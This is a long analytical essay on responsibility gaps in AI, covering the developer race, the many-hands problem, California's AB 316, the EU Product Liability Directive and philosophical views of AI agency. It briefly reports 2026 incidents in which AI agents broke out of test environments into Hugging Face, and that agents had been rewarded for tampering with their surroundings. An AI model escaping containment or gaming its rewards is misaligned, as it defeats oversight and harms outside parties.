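Unlike the households in the village, the developers cannot plead ignorance, because they have published their view that the race is dangerous. Their remaining excuse is compulsion, and whether it holds depends on what options they realistically had. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and name competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the obstacles. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's decision to pause some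 of its training after the Hugging Face break-in suggest that a company can slow down alone to some extent. Like Aristotle's captain, who throws cargo overboard to save his ship, a developer that gives up part of its lead suffers a real loss but survives.

Suppose a developer slowed down as much as it could without handing the lead to someone more careless, told the public how dangerous it thought the race was, and pressed for a law that would bind everyone. It would be hard to blame that developer for the remaining risk. If every developer did the same, there would be a many-hands gap, because people could reasonably object to the danger but nobody in the industry would be culpable for it. It is doubtful that any developer has done all of this. Soon after the February revision, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic was doing less to get regulation than its own argument implied it should.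 Amodei's November essay, which proposes federal legislation, partly answers that criticism.

### If the machines were predictable

Even if no developer is culpable for the race, one person who ran all the leading developers would be to blame for knowingly taking a risk in order to go faster, because she would have no rivals to point to. The answer to the one-person question is therefore no. Imagining a single owner was awkward for the 2010 stock market crash because a single owner would leave no market. It is useful here because the developers' only excuse is that they have rivals.

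Even if a careful person could foresee everything a model would do, developers would still have a reason to save time on protection against people. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's revision weakened this protection. The company had made a future commitment to a demanding security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights, but now only recommends it for the whole industry. A state that stole a predictable model could still use it for cyberattacks. The race would therefore create risk even if models were predictable, and any responsibility gap it produces is a many-hands gap. It differs from the gap at Anthropic's hacking tests, where two firms each knew half of the facts, because all the developers know about the race but none of them controls it.

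Amodei's two main worries are that AI systems that help build their successors may advance faster than people can understand them, and that a swarm more capable than July's could do enormous damage. Both would still be less serious if people could foresee what the systems would do. The race would then endanger fewer lives, but the question of who was to blame for it would be the same.

### Four confusions

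People debating AI policy often discuss the race between developers together with the machines' behaviour, so they can mistake an answer about one for an answer about the other.

Suppose a senator asks a chief executive why her company began training a new model before it had repaired the barriers that the last one got through, and she replies that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. This is an easy mistake to make. The senator asked about a decision by people who already knew that their models were unpredictable, which was a reason to wait. Alberto comes close to dropping the distinction between a model's behaviour and its developer's decisions when he writes that it is "irrelevant" whether the year's hacks were autonomous behaviour or industry-wide negligence. He may be right for his purpose, which is to explain why the public now takes AI safety seriously, but it is the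 main question for anyone who wants to know who should answer for the hacks.

Explainability methods, which show why a model gave a particular output, and rules that a person must approve each release can help to close an autonomy gap, but they do not remove the pressure to race. The manager who signs the approval feels the same pressure as her company, and may sign because a rival will release its model next week. Better explanations might even speed up the race by making each developer confident enough to take the next step sooner.

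The White House Accord could encourage this mistake. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. By then they will also announce controls meant to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Controls like these might have prevented the July break-in, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, so it would be wrong to present them as the government's answer to the call for a slower pace. Inspection can help with pacing, since Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but the companies would still have to make that promise.

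Even if nobody is to blame for the race, someone can still be to blame for an accident that happens during it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. Boeing was at fault for hiding them, even though it may not have been at fault for having a strong competitor.

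Amodei warns against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He rightly wants every developer to act as if it had happened to them. But OpenAI alone decided to resume the tests on 7 July, and putting one person in charge of collecting warnings would have barely slowed it in the race. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the break-in was the industry's fault and not OpenAI's, though OpenAI's complaint about California's lawsuit could lead readers to do so. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion himself. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that responsibility for harm "should be apportioned based on fault".

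The last confusion is to expect that an agreement to slow down would make a model controllable. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) asks whether the world needs a global agreement on pace to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment, and favours certified containment, rapid reporting of incidents and full liability for negligence instead. This is a convincing response to the July break-in, because companies that train their models half as fast can still leave the same weakness in their barriers. Musk's version of slowing down, which would withhold new capabilities from the public, would not have helped either, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

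Amodei avoids this mistake because he asks what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks they could have done little with it in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic is using its own delay partly for this. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Delay alone makes no model safer, and the work may not succeed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

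### Agreements, inspectors and laws

The right remedy depends on what the developers want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would break an agreement to slow down even if it were sure the other would keep it, so only a penalty can hold them to it. But if each would prefer to slow down and only fears that the other won't, proof that the other is slowing down may be enough.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race between two sides. The result depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain the two sides are that there is a prize. In one outcome, called Trust, both sides prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, Preemption, both race. In a third, Subversion, the leader pauses and the other side races to catch up.

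The developers' public statements suggest that they are in the Trust outcome, but they give up nothing by making such statements. Il Foglio treats Amodei's promise on evaluators as credible because it requires a sacrifice from Anthropic, whereas his other two steps would also restrict his competitors. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current positions.

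Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a private agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a pact between competitors to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for a new exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules will protect established companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. Such suspicion is reasonable, because the same agreement could delay a dangerous model and keep prices high. There is less reason for it if a public authority sets the limit and the companies only supply information.

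A limit also requires a way to check that companies are keeping to it. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. AI development is harder to check because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

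Outsiders can see little of Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because it had already mentioned a delay in the documents for its sale of shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. A law could create a similar legal risk by requiring developers to report the start of each large training run, with penalties for lying, and evaluators inside the companies could check the reports.

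Amodei thinks regulating all US frontier developers is the most effective way to slow down, because regulation also binds those unwilling to do so. The American Conservative quotes him to attack this view, but it follows from the argument Anthropic made in February. A law that binds every US rival removes the main reason for thinking that slowing down is pointless. If only foreign developers could take over the work, and they replaced 30% of the effect in the invented example, slowing down would save 7,000 expected lives instead of 1,000.

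Such a law would also change who can be blamed, because a company that broke it could not use the race as an excuse. Officials may already bear some responsibility for not having one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared in August, argues that the US government could require its companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation. If that is right, the government could have slowed them all, which no single developer could do. Trump's defence would be that slowing down would let China win, which is the same excuse that developers make about their competitors.

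The many-hands gap is most plausible in the race between countries, because no government can require both the United States and China to slow down. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long an American law could slow them before China caught up. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips.

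The preprint gives some reason to doubt that chip limits will end the race. In its model, the trailing side stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The model has only two players and four quantities, so it leaves out a great deal, including the time that chip limits might gain. But it suggests that the United States should show Beijing what happened in U.S. laboratories in July. That information could go through the incident-reporting hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up.

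## Liability law in California and the European Union

Even if AI developers agreed to slow down, their systems would still sometimes hurt people, and a court may be able to award the victims compensation when nobody is to blame. California and the European Union have both recently changed their laws with AI in mind. California removed one defense available to defendants. The EU extended its product liability rule to software, so that manufacturers must pay for harm from defective software whether or not they were careless.

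### An excuse that California no longer accepts

The Californian rule began as AB 316, a bill the governor signed in October 2025. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

The rule is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to the firm that trains a model, the firm that adapts it and the business that uses it. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is broad enough to include Matthias's learning elevator.

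Defendants may still make other arguments and present evidence about causation or foreseeability, or evidence that someone else shares the fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify its effect on these defences and evidence.

These exceptions matter because AB 316 creates no new duty of care. California already had a general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A company can no longer avoid liability by telling a jury that its agent made its own decision. It can still say that nobody taking ordinary care would have expected the agent to act as it did, which is a large part of Matthias's argument. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

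If Marta's nursery were in California, AB 316 would bar her from arguing that she isn't liable for the customer's broken leg because the cart acted autonomously. But she could tell the jury about her precautions, and it would probably find that she had taken ordinary care. The customer would then get nothing from her for negligence. AB 316 closes the autonomy gap only in the sense that a machine's independence no longer excuses anyone by itself. If nobody was careless, the victim may still bear the loss.

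The law does even less to settle responsibility when many people contribute to a harm. Each defendant may blame the others, and the jury must divide the fault among them, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the car's driver.

### A European rule that does not depend on fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, meaning a manufacturer owes compensation even if it took every care. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

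Software now counts as a product, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software used over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products people will use with it.

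The directive gives the victim many possible defendants. The manufacturer may be a firm that develops a product, puts its own name on somebody else's, or makes one for its own use. The maker of a component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product and it made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if there is neither, against the company that stores and ships the product. If the victim cannot identify any of these parties in the EU, a shop becomes liable if it fails within a month to name one of them or its own supplier.

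When several of these operators are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them, which may then try to recover part of it from the others. An operator still owes the victim the full sum if an outsider also helped cause the damage, but may owe less if the victim was also at fault. Joint liability therefore removes one difficulty of many hands for the victim, because the operators must work out their shares among themselves. But it applies only to parties that are already liable. The parents of the sick child in the village could not use it against the fifty households, because no household made or sold a defective product.

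The directive also helps victims who cannot find out how a product works. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm need only show that this is likely. Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions.

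### Matthias's argument as a legal defence

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the claim by Matthias's elevator manufacturer that nobody could have known, but it is harder to use.

The manufacturer has to prove this defence, and showing that it did not know about the defect is not enough. If a specialist laboratory could have found the fault in Marta's cart, she would be liable even if no reasonable nursery owner would have paid for the test. The defence also depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not the particular error, so the maker of the pharmacy's program could not use it if a tester could have found that the program confused two drug names.

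The relevant knowledge also includes what scientists learn while the manufacturer still controls the product. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. A developer that runs a language model on its own computers therefore cannot rely on what scientists knew on the day of release. A manufacturer can normally also argue that a defect arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. The elevator's manufacturer could therefore hardly argue that the machine had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

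Countries may differ on this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out. So if nobody anywhere could have discovered the fault in Marta's cart, she would owe the customer nothing under the directive's rules in Germany, but she would have to pay under Finland's draft law. The defence leaves a legal version of the autonomy gap in the countries that keep it. Those countries could try to close the gap for learning machines, because the directive lets states remove the defence for a specific category of products if doing so serves the public interest and is proportionate.

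### Countries that are late

Victims cannot fully rely on the directive until it becomes national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, as of August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this process. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

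Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicted in November that many EU states would struggle to meet the deadline. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed the new law on 19 November, but with a start date of 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland's government said it would be on time, but it had not published a draft by 4 December.

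A victim in a country that adopts the new rules late would probably have to use the old ones at first. That may matter a good deal for AI, since one purpose of the Swedish reform is to extend liability from physical products to standalone software. Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed a similar extension in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

### One claim under both laws

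Suppose a heating company runs an AI agent that controls its customers' boilers. The company assembled the agent itself and offers it under its own name, but it uses one firm's language model and reads thermostats through another firm's tool. When a thermostat loses its connection, the tool keeps reporting the last temperature it received. The tool's manual mentions this in a footnote. The model's developer has never heard of the tool, and nobody at the heating company thought to test for a lost connection. One freezing night, the thermostat in the house of Ines, who is 80, loses its connection. The tool keeps reporting 21 degrees, so the agent turns off her boiler, and she goes to hospital with hypothermia.

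Suppose she claims $200,000 in California: $80,000 for medical bills and $120,000 for pain and suffering. AB 316 prevents the model's developer and the heating company from arguing that the agent turned off the boiler on its own. It is less clear whether the law covers the toolmaker, which might argue that it never developed, modified or used any AI. All three can argue that they could not have foreseen the accident, and each can blame the other two.

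Suppose the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the heating company, 30 per cent on the toolmaker and 10 per cent on the model's developer, and the heating company is bankrupt. Under Proposition 51, which California's voters passed in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. Ines therefore receives $128,000 from the two solvent firms, made up of the full $80,000 for economic losses and 40 per cent of the $120,000 for pain and suffering. If the jury decides that nobody was careless, her negligence claim fails. She could also sue over a defective product, but American lawyers dispute whether software is a product.

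In the EU, Ines would not have to show that anyone was careless. The heating company is the manufacturer, and she could argue that an agent that turns off the heating because of an old reading is not as safe as she was entitled to expect. If she could not explain why the boiler stopped, the court could order the company to produce its records. In Germany, the court could also order the toolmaker to produce its records, even if she had not sued the toolmaker.

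The model and the tool are components. The toolmaker is liable if its tool was defective and made the agent defective. It might argue that the tool worked as the manual described and that the fault lay in the heating company's design. The model's developer can make that argument even more strongly. If the court held the toolmaker liable, Ines could collect the whole sum from it, even with the heating company bankrupt. If the court held only the heating company liable, joint liability would not help her, and she would depend on insurance or on a compensation fund, which the directive allows but does not require.

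| The defendant's argument | California negligence claim | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | Barred | No defence |
| We took ordinary care | Succeeds if the jury agrees | No defence |
| Nobody could have discovered the fault | Evidence that the harm was unforeseeable | A defence if the manufacturer proves it, except where national law excludes it |
| Another firm was also at fault | Reduces the payment for pain and suffering | Does not reduce what the victim can collect |

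The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, together with the losses that follow from them. If the agent had left the boiler alone but overcharged Ines by €5,000, she could not claim under the directive. Her case would also be harder if the heating company had subscribed to an agent that another firm made and sold under its own name. That firm would then be the manufacturer, and Ines would generally have to prove fault under national law to recover from the heating company.

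### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to help with claims of that kind, the AI Liability Directive. It would have given people with non-contractual claims involving AI a right to evidence and the benefit of rebuttable presumptions. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) describes the plan's abrupt end. In January 2025 Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, published a timetable for adopting it within about a year. A consultation opened on 3 February, and eight days later the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal.

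The Commission said it was dropping the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". There was evidence for this, since the Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission also wanted to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

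The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the argument over EU liability rules for AI. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act in October. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. The new Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like the charger, so her stronger point was that a liability act should cover testing and development.

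Existing law does leave a gap there. The directive exempts a manufacturer that never put the product on the market or into service, and only natural persons can claim under it. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running an unreleased research model, and Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used the directive even if it had been in force. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the Parliament see a gap in the law on such experiments. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

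Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer. The decree offers roughly the same help as the withdrawn EU directive and goes further on insurance, but it applies only in Italy.

### Contributors without a role

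Kokalari's reply depends on how well the AI Act deals with harms that have many contributors, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt examine in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act assigns duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. In Ines's case, the model's developer is the model provider, and the heating company is both system provider and deployer. The toolmaker has no role under the Act, although its tool supplied the false reading.

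Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest many-hands problem with AI agents, because the tools an agent can use largely determine what it can do and what harm it can cause. The Act leaves this mainly to contracts between the firms. Under the Act, deployers and system providers are also supposed to manage risks using what the model's developer discloses, but the developer cannot anticipate everything that will happen once somebody connects its model to particular tools. When agents from different firms interact, no single firm can get the information needed to manage the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, should pool what the Act already requires firms to report. This would give it a view across many firms, a little like the exchange's view of the market in 2010.

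The Product Liability Directive covers some of the people whom the AI Act misses, since a toolmaker can be liable for a defective component. But it applies only after someone has suffered harm, and it does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the tool and the model work safely together. The AI Act itself gives victims no right to sue, so a regulator would have to act.

### Paying without blame

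Strict liability has advantages over trying to establish who was at fault. It compensates victims, who may need money for a carer or a new boiler more than a finding of blame. It also gives firms a reason to be careful without requiring a court to decide what care would have been reasonable. Suppose each of the pharmacy chain's twenty yearly errors causes €30,000 of harm and the chain must pay for all of them, a total of €600,000. A second check that prevents fifteen errors saves the chain €450,000, so it will buy the check if that costs less. If the check costs more, the chain still compensates the patients as part of the cost of using the program.

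Many people would say that strict liability is enough for an accident like Marta's, because it seems fairer for her or her insurer to bear the cost than for the customer to. It also lets her compensate him without admitting to a fault she did not commit, which may help protect her from becoming a scapegoat.

Strict liability is much less satisfactory when somebody knew better. A firm that ignored three warnings pays the same compensation for a broken leg as one that tested its product for a year. Unlike a conviction for corporate manslaughter, the payment does not imply that anyone behaved badly, so it leaves John Danaher's retribution gap open. The right to evidence can help, because court-ordered records may show who knew what. But a firm can settle before it has to produce them or explain what happened, and courts may restrict access to trade secrets.

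Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds the firm's value. Suppose a developer worth €100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €50 billion, but the developer can lose at most €100 billion, so its expected loss is only €1 billion, and liability gives it a fiftieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, and Germany's parliament has asked its government to consider it, though only for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. For a danger of that size, a rule that stops the firm from taking the risk is more useful than a right to sue it afterwards.

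### A race is not a defective product

None of these laws makes anyone liable for the race between AI developers. A claimant must show that harm has already happened, and the race mainly increases the risk of future harm. If a disaster does happen, the victims can sue the developer whose model caused it, but not the rivals whose competition made that developer hurry, because the rivals' products did not hurt anyone. Under the directive, the developer must pay the victims in full and can seek a contribution only from operators liable for the same damage. AB 316 does not help either, because it stops a developer from blaming its machine, not from blaming its competitors.

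California's courts have come close to holding a whole industry liable. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The state's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. But those manufacturers had all sold the same harmful drug. If AI developers release separate models and only one causes a disaster, the developers have in common only that they competed, which is lawful.

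Liability may still affect the race indirectly. Every developer that sells in the EU faces the same rules, so a company that spends more on safety than its rivals is at less of a disadvantage if those rivals must pay for the injuries they cause. The development-risk defence has the opposite effect because it depends on what scientists are able to discover. If the whole industry, in its hurry, skips the research that would reveal its models' defects, more of those defects will count as undiscoverable.

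## Whether the two gaps are one problem

Strict liability and joint liability address different gaps. Still, some philosophers think the two gaps are one problem, and many writers on AI treat them as one without arguing for it. The six cases give a first reason to doubt that they are one problem.

| Case | Still no one to blame if one person did everything? | Still no one to blame if the machine were predictable? | Was anyone to blame? |
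|---|---|---|---|
| Herald of Free Enterprise | No | Yes | Several people |
| Learning elevator and autonomous weapon | Yes | No | Nobody, if everyone took care |
| Uber test car | No | Yes | The operator, and arguably others |
| Stock market crash of 2010 | No | Yes | Possibly nobody |
| AI agent break-ins of 2026 | No | Yes, if the harm is another escape | Probably |
| Race between AI developers | No | Yes | Disputed |

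Where somebody was to blame, the answers show only where a gap would have come from if everyone had had a fair excuse. Five of the six rows match, but the cases were picked as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that many hands are the usual problem and unpredictable machines a rare one. The ferry and the elevator would need opposite changes. The ferry's doors were already predictable, and putting one person in charge would have removed any excuse on the Herald. That change would have done nothing for the stranded executive, but a predictable machine would have helped.

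### Three views of AI agency

Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) nevertheless argues that the responsibility gap in AI is an older problem under a new name. His 2024 extended abstract of the same name sets out the steps. He begins with the control condition, which he thinks AI systems breach. Other philosophers have responded by widening the concept of responsibility, denying that the gap exists or matters, or inventing new concepts to fill it. He sees weaknesses in all of these responses, so he asks what kind of agent an AI system is.

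He considers whether an AI system is a moral agent that bears responsibility, a moral agent that bears none, or not a moral agent at all. If it is a responsible moral agent, he says, we should understand it as we understand responsible group agents such as companies. On either of the other views, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. We must therefore either trace the gap back to many human contributors or stop insisting on individual responsibility and accept that collectives can be responsible.

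In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List defends the comparison with companies. He points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, and tentatively concludes that some AI systems might, like companies, qualify as responsible agents. If he is right, an AI system itself may be to blame even when no person is, which would close the gap.

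But List's parallel between companies and machines does not turn a single machine into a group. If Marta's cart were a responsible agent, it would be an individual, much like an employee who had injured a customer, because it has no members and takes no votes. The parallel does give people who already hold companies responsible a reason not to exclude machines merely because they aren't human. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, give a reason to reject the parallel itself. They treat institutions as moral agents only because the people in them are moral agents, and they hold that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

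The idea of a moral agent without responsibility comes from Floridi and Sanders. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Letras Libres, they hold that anything that causes moral good or harm is a moral agent and must answer for it, even if it lacks the mental states that responsibility requires. The essayist thinks these conditions are too weak and is tempted to conclude that "answering" in this sense is closer to a legal idea than a moral one.

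It makes little difference to Llorca Albareda's argument whether one accepts this account or denies that machines are moral agents, because on either view the machine cannot bear the blame and only people are left. The rest of the argument is presumably that many people contribute to an AI system, so the difficulty of blaming any of them is the problem of many hands.

The last step doesn't follow. No view about agency implies that many people contribute to a machine; firms usually build machines that way. And even when many people contribute, that doesn't show their number causes the gap. If one person had done all the work and would still have had an excuse, the number of people did not cause the gap.

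Starting only from control is also too narrow, because the argument can then miss that Marta's lack of knowledge excused her.

### One maker and one user

The reduction is hardest to defend for a machine with one maker and one user. Suppose that before the accident Marta had built a second cart and sold it to Tomas, who runs a garden centre. She tested it, he followed her instructions, and it hit one of his customers because of a fault that nobody could have discovered. Only two people were involved, and both can describe everything they did. If Tomas had built the cart himself, he would have been just as surprised by the collision.

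A defender of the reduction could reply that every machine has more than two people behind it. Different people made the camera and the motor, and hundreds of volunteers may have written the software that Marta downloaded. That is true, but none of them knew of the fault either. Bringing the contributors together could have saved the cleaner in TU Delft's washing powder example, but it would not have revealed the fault in Tomas's cart.

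Another reply is to count the cart as one of the hands. But the gap would then exist because nobody can blame the cart, even if there were only one other hand. This reply keeps the name "many hands" but gives up the explanation that the gap comes from the number of contributors.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a different response, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that does cover small cases. Nyholm argues that an AI system and a person often act together, even when we attribute the action to the system alone. If an adult and a child rob a bank under the adult's direction, the adult is accountable for the robbery. Similarly, a person who directs an AI agent may be accountable for what they do together.

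This works well for a user who sets the goal and oversees the work. But it finds somebody responsible, so it leaves no gap to reduce to the problem of many hands. It also fits Tomas only in part. He managed the cart as the adult managed the child, but the adult wanted a robbery, while Tomas wanted his trays moved. He is answerable, in Himmelreich's sense, for using the cart, but not necessarily culpable for the injury.

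Llorca Albareda's best reply may be that there is no gap here, because the injury was an accident and blame is out of place. Many people would agree. But if he excludes every case without many contributors as an accident, the reduction becomes true by definition. He would also have to call the deaths of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers an accident if one person had both programmed the weapon and sent it out, and people are less likely to accept that.

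Llorca Albareda accepts that AI creates new things to be responsible for, namely the large and complex databases behind AI systems and the criteria developers use in training. He also thinks AI has more impact than other technologies because AI systems are everywhere and growing in number.

The break-ins of 2026 support his view of training. OpenAI's records showed that it had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, and a person can answer for the choice of what to reward. But the complexity of the data and the training is also a large part of why nobody can foresee what such systems will do. So the features he sets aside as special to AI include the source of the autonomy gap, which he had argued was not a separate problem.

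### Different in kind, or a new version of the old

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes AI agency as the "unquestionable" cause of the responsibility gap and predicts that this agency will grow exponentially with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Lauwaert and Oimann also separate the two problems, as their contrast between the ferry and a true responsibility gap showed.

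Groups of people can produce responsibility gaps with no machine involved, so "unquestionable" is too strong. Suppose a three-member hospital board will buy a scanner only if it is both safe and affordable. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Carla thinks it is affordable but unsafe. A majority judges it safe and a different majority judges it affordable, so the hospital buys a scanner that two of the three did not want. If it injures a patient, Carla can say that she warned against it, Ben that he opposed the purchase, and Ana that she couldn't have bought it alone.

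*Higher-Order Responsibility* reports a result by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this type. If a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap and never fragments responsibility, then one member must dictate every decision. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. The result gives a more formal reason for asking the one-person question, since asking it means imagining a dictator. It does not imply that every committee leaves a gap, because some only fragment responsibility, which is a milder outcome, as in the case of the Herald.

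Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a position between the two. They argue that bureaucracies and companies could already produce a gap in culpability before learning machines did, and that AI creates new versions of it and makes it more visible. They add that opaque and unpredictable systems make it harder for any individual to meet the conditions of intention, foreseeability and control. They criticise "fatalists" such as Matthias and Sparrow for treating the gap as new and intractable, and "deflationists" such as Simpson and Müller for underestimating what is new. They also distrust the focus on "autonomous systems", because philosophers disagree about what machine autonomy is and the dispute distracts from problems with simpler AI.

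This account fits the six cases better than either extreme. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the crowded network of people around an automated car and the unpredictability of the car itself as separate sources of difficulty, but they call the result of both the culpability gap. The single name does no harm as long as readers remember that the sources are separate. The history of bureaucracies shows that a gap can exist without a learning machine, but not that a gap requires many people, and Marta's cart suggests that it doesn't.

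Opacity and unpredictability are also different problems. The pharmacy chain's program may be opaque, since nobody can say why it misread a particular prescription, yet its error rate is easy to predict. In the 2010 crash, anyone could have understood the fund's rule of selling at 9 per cent of volume, but nobody could have predicted its effect among thousands of other traders. Explaining the individual machines would have helped the pharmacy's patients understand their cases, but done little for the people who sold shares that afternoon.

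### What merging gains and loses

Llorca Albareda's main complaint is that AI ethics pays too little attention to its own boundaries. He borrows the term "ethical proliferation" from Sætra and Danaher, who worried that every new technology would acquire its own ethics. The complaint is fair, because Thompson had been writing about overseers and scattered warnings for decades before OpenAI's staff failed to put their warnings together. Anyone who saw the break-in only as a problem about autonomous machines would have had no reason to read him.

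Porter and colleagues also place AI within this older tradition, calling its use "an exacerbated case" of the problem of many hands. Just before this, they observe that the people who make and use AI do not clearly meet the usual conditions of control and knowledge for responsibility, so their paper raises both problems. But their tool helps mainly with the problem of many hands. It is a way to diagram who is responsible for what and in which sense, and it distinguishes causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

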